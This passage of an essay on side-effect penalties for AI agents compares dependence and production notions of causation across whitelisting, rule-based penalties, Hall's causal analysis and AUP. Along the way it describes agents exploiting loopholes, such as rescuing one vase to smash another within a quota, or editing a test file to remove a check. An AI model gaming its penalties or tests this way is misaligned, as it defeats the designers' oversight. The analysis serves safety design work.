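Basic whitelisting follows actual events more closely than the starting-state baseline does. It penalizes an agent for smashing a vase even if the agent replaces it with an identical one. But the formula doesn't account for who or what made a change, so it also penalizes the agent for the bystander's accidents. By the tests used here, whitelisting alone measures neither what depended on the agent nor what the agent produced.

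TurnTrout acknowledges that this gives the agent a reason to interfere, and calls the problem "clinginess". The post tested the whitelist in 100 random grid worlds, with moderate noise in the agent's object recognition. The agent with a whitelist reached every goal without a side effect, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases. This experiment could not reveal clinginess, because the post describes nothing else in those worlds that could break a vase.

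With the quota, the results match the dependence verdicts for the final breakage, leaving omissions aside. In the comments, Victoria Krakovna suggested a similar repair, which would penalize only changes that would not have happened by default. TurnTrout replied that this would still penalize the agent for people's reactions to it.

The quota also has a loophole, because it counts changes by kind and doesn't track particular events. If the belt is about to break one vase, the agent can rescue it and smash another. One vase breaks either way, so the agent stays within its quota and receives no penalty, even though it produced the second vase's breakage and that breakage depended on it.

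Whitelisting can miss damage even when the agent causes it directly. In TurnTrout's example, passing a strong magnet over a hard drive wipes the data but leaves an object that still looks like a hard drive.

### Rules about the agent's path

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, penalize steps instead of changes. Their method is for language-model agents that do tasks such as calling a bank for a customer. Such an agent can get the right result in an unacceptable way, for example by calling outside business hours or skipping the bank's identity checks, and a reward for the result alone gives it no reason to avoid this. They keep that reward and add fixed rules. Before each action takes effect, a program checks the current state and the proposed action against the rules. A violation subtracts λ from the agent's reward, and fulfilling an obligation, such as completing a required check, adds β.

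The method was tested on a benchmark where a small language model issues real commands to a computer. A penalty for destructive commands, such as deleting a database, cut violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. The model completed about a tenth of the tasks with or without the penalty. It took about three times as many productive actions with the penalty, so it had not simply become passive.

This penalty works like a production penalty when a deletion would have happened anyway. If the agent deletes files that a scheduled clean-up would have removed a minute later, it still receives the full penalty of λ.

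The results in the vase cases depend on the rules the designer writes. If the only rule is against striking vases, the agent incurs a penalty only in the idle backup case. If the designer adds a rule against putting vases on a running belt, the agent also incurs a penalty in the delayed effect case, and the penalties then match what the agent produced in all five cases.

That match comes from the designer's choice of rules. If the belt ended level with a table, the vase would ride safely, but the agent would still incur the penalty λ for putting it on the belt. The designer could add an exception for level belts, but the program would then be checking the table's height, still without tracking the vase. The rules use only the action and the state before it, so the penalty cannot depend on anything that happens later and does not trace a causal chain.

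Li and Shi also advise designers to "penalize *commission*, never omission". Their reason is practical, though the advice resembles Hall's view that omissions produce nothing. If every unproductive step is penalized, an agent can minimize its penalty by taking no steps. They found a similar collapse in theorem proving, where penalizing failed steps without rewarding success brought the success rate to essentially zero in all three training runs.

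The distinction between commission and omission also differs from the distinction between production and dependence. Taking away the net is a commission, but it does not produce the breakage. The same is true of one violation that Li and Shi list for software agents, in which an agent edits a test file and may remove the check that would have caught a faulty program. Their rules can penalize the edit, but a production penalty for the later failure would not.

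The main weakness of listed rules is that somebody has to think of each one, which is the problem that led researchers to impact penalties. Li and Shi chose their rules by hand and leave automatic discovery as an open problem. On an airline customer-service benchmark, where the hard part is working out which permissible change the customer wants, even well-chosen rules never did better than the reward for results alone.

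They also tried replacing the rules with a copy of the model that judged its own behaviour. The copy detected obvious violations but almost none that required remembering earlier steps, such as overwriting a file without having read it. A learned judge of what the agent produced would need to remember earlier steps, because it would have to connect a breakage with something the agent did many steps before.

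### Following the chain backwards

A penalty could trace production in a grid world by working backwards from the damage, using a simplified version of Hall's analysis. When a vase breaks, the program finds the smallest set of events one step earlier that was enough to break it at that moment. It then repeats this for each event in that set, and so on back to the start. If any of these events is one of the agent's actions, the agent receives a penalty of 1.

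In the delayed effect case, the trail leads from the drop through the vase's earlier positions on the belt to the moment when the agent put it there. In the idle backup case, it leads straight to the blow. The belt was still three steps from breaking the vase, so it was not enough to break the vase at that moment. (If the blow and the drop coincided, there would be two sufficient sets, and the program would also need Hall's method of matching each one to a simpler case.)

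When the agent removes the net, the trail consists of the vase and the moving belt. The net's absence is not an event, so the program never reaches the agent's action. The same is true when the agent stands by. In the bystander case, the trail leads to the person who pushed the vase. The penalties are therefore 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, which match the production verdicts.

Hall's test is whether an outcome would have occurred if *only* certain events had been present. To apply it, a program still has to work out what would have happened in imaginary situations, and Hall anticipates the objection that this is dependence under another name. He does not mind if people call the test a counterfactual analysis, as long as they don't confuse it with one that starts from dependence. The two kinds of analysis give different answers in the idle backup case. The vase would have ended up broken without the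 blow, so that outcome did not depend on the blow. But the blow still passes Hall's test, because the vase would have broken if nothing had been present except the vase and the blow.

A more serious difficulty is that such a penalty would trace effects too far. Suppose the agent dusts a vase and puts it back in the same place, and a visitor knocks it over the next day. The visitor's push was not enough by itself, because there had to be a vase to push, and the vase was there because the agent had put it down. The agent therefore gets a penalty of 1, even though the vase would have been in the same spot if the agent had never touched it. The problem is worse if the agent rescues a vase, because it is then penalized for whatever happens to the vase afterwards.

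This follows from what Hall calls the "egalitarian" relation he set out to analyse. A full list of a forest fire's causes includes the oxygen and the dry wood as well as the lightning, and a list of the causes of today's snowfall may go back to the Big Bang. In conversation, people mention only the causes that stand out.

A designer would need some way to limit the trail's length. The designer could make the penalty smaller for longer trails, but an agent could then avoid most of it by using a slow belt. Stopping the trail at other people's decisions would spare the agent a penalty for the visitor's accident, but it would also spare the agent a penalty for talking the visitor into smashing the vase.

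Production penalties also miss damage that the agent allows by removing a safeguard, and no cut-off can fix this. An agent could remove every net in the building and never be penalized for a vase that a net would have saved. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the designer wants the penalty for.

### When the purpose is attribution

Krakovna and colleagues want the penalty to leave out changes the agent did not cause, so that the agent has no incentive to interfere with them.

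If the only reason for attribution is to prevent interference, either kind of causation is enough. In the sushi restaurant, neither a dependence penalty with a noop baseline nor a production penalty for the loss of the dish gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt.

But attribution can also mean establishing who is answerable for damage, and then the two kinds of penalty lead to different results. The best case for a production penalty involves two robots that strike the same vase at the same moment, each hard enough to break it. If either had done nothing, the other would still have broken the vase, so neither receives a dependence penalty for the breakage. By Hall's method of matching, both blows produced the breakage, so both robots receive a production penalty. As more agents work side by side, it becomes easier to excuse any one of them because the damage would have happened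 anyway.

The net example is the best case for measuring dependence. Hall says that people who want an explanation may be asking what led up to an event, which is answered by listing its producers, or why the event happened when something else was in place to prevent it. An investigator who asks what broke the vase will learn about the belt, but has to ask why it broke when there was a net to learn about the agent.

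Researchers who want attribution usually write a formula for dependence. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* describes the change "caused by" an action, then expresses it as the difference between the Q-values of that action and of doing nothing. *CARGO* (2026), which concerns cooperative driving, says that an agent bears "causal responsibility" when its action creates more risk than a safer alternative would have. This is also dependence, but the baseline is the safer alternative rather than doing nothing. Under this definition, an agent that let a vase fall would be responsible if it could have caught it, since catching it was safer.

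Definitions of harm show the same division. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) distinguishes counterfactual accounts, in which a decision harms someone if they would have been better off without it, from causal accounts, in which a decision harms someone if it is a cause of harm. On a counterfactual account, smashing the doomed vase does its owner almost no harm. A causal account can count the full loss if its definition of a cause includes the blow. But the paper's formula for the causal account also measures harm against a baseline decision, one that led to a harmless outcome.

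Some questions about responsibility can't be answered with either kind of causation. TurnTrout lists several ways of starting a forest fire, including lighting it directly, persuading someone else to light it, and setting off a "butterfly effect" that ends in a fire. In every case, the fire depends on the action and a chain of events can connect the two. The cases differ in how far the person intended or could have foreseen the fire.

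### When the purpose is to keep options open

Turner and colleagues instead want the agent to remain able to pursue the correct goal after its designers correct the reward. They want to keep *regret* low, meaning how far the agent falls short of what it could have achieved under the correct reward.

For this purpose, the penalty should measure what depended on the agent. Suppose a machine in the factory stands under a beam that is certain to fall and crush it tonight, and nobody will need the machine before then. If the agent smashes it this afternoon, the designers lose nothing they would otherwise have had tomorrow. A penalty on what the agent produced would still make the agent go out of its way to spare the machine. If the agent instead unbolted the support under a sound beam, and the beam fell and crushed a machine, that penalty would not count the loss.

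Taken literally, the purpose requires measuring more dependence on the agent than AUP does. If the agent could prop up the falling beam and doesn't, the designers are as badly off as if it had smashed a machine that was in no danger. But AUP gives a penalty of zero for doing nothing. Turner and colleagues have a reason for this limit, because they also don't want agents to interfere with changes already under way, such as workers going about their jobs.

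The best argument for adding a production penalty, even for this purpose, is that the agent may be wrong about what would have happened. Suppose the machine is worth 100 and the beam has a 30% chance of holding, but the agent puts the chance at 1%. It calculates an expected dependence penalty of 1 for smashing the machine, when the correct figure is 30. If walking around the machine lowers the agent's score by 2, the agent will smash it. A production penalty of 100 would apply whatever the agent believed about the beam.
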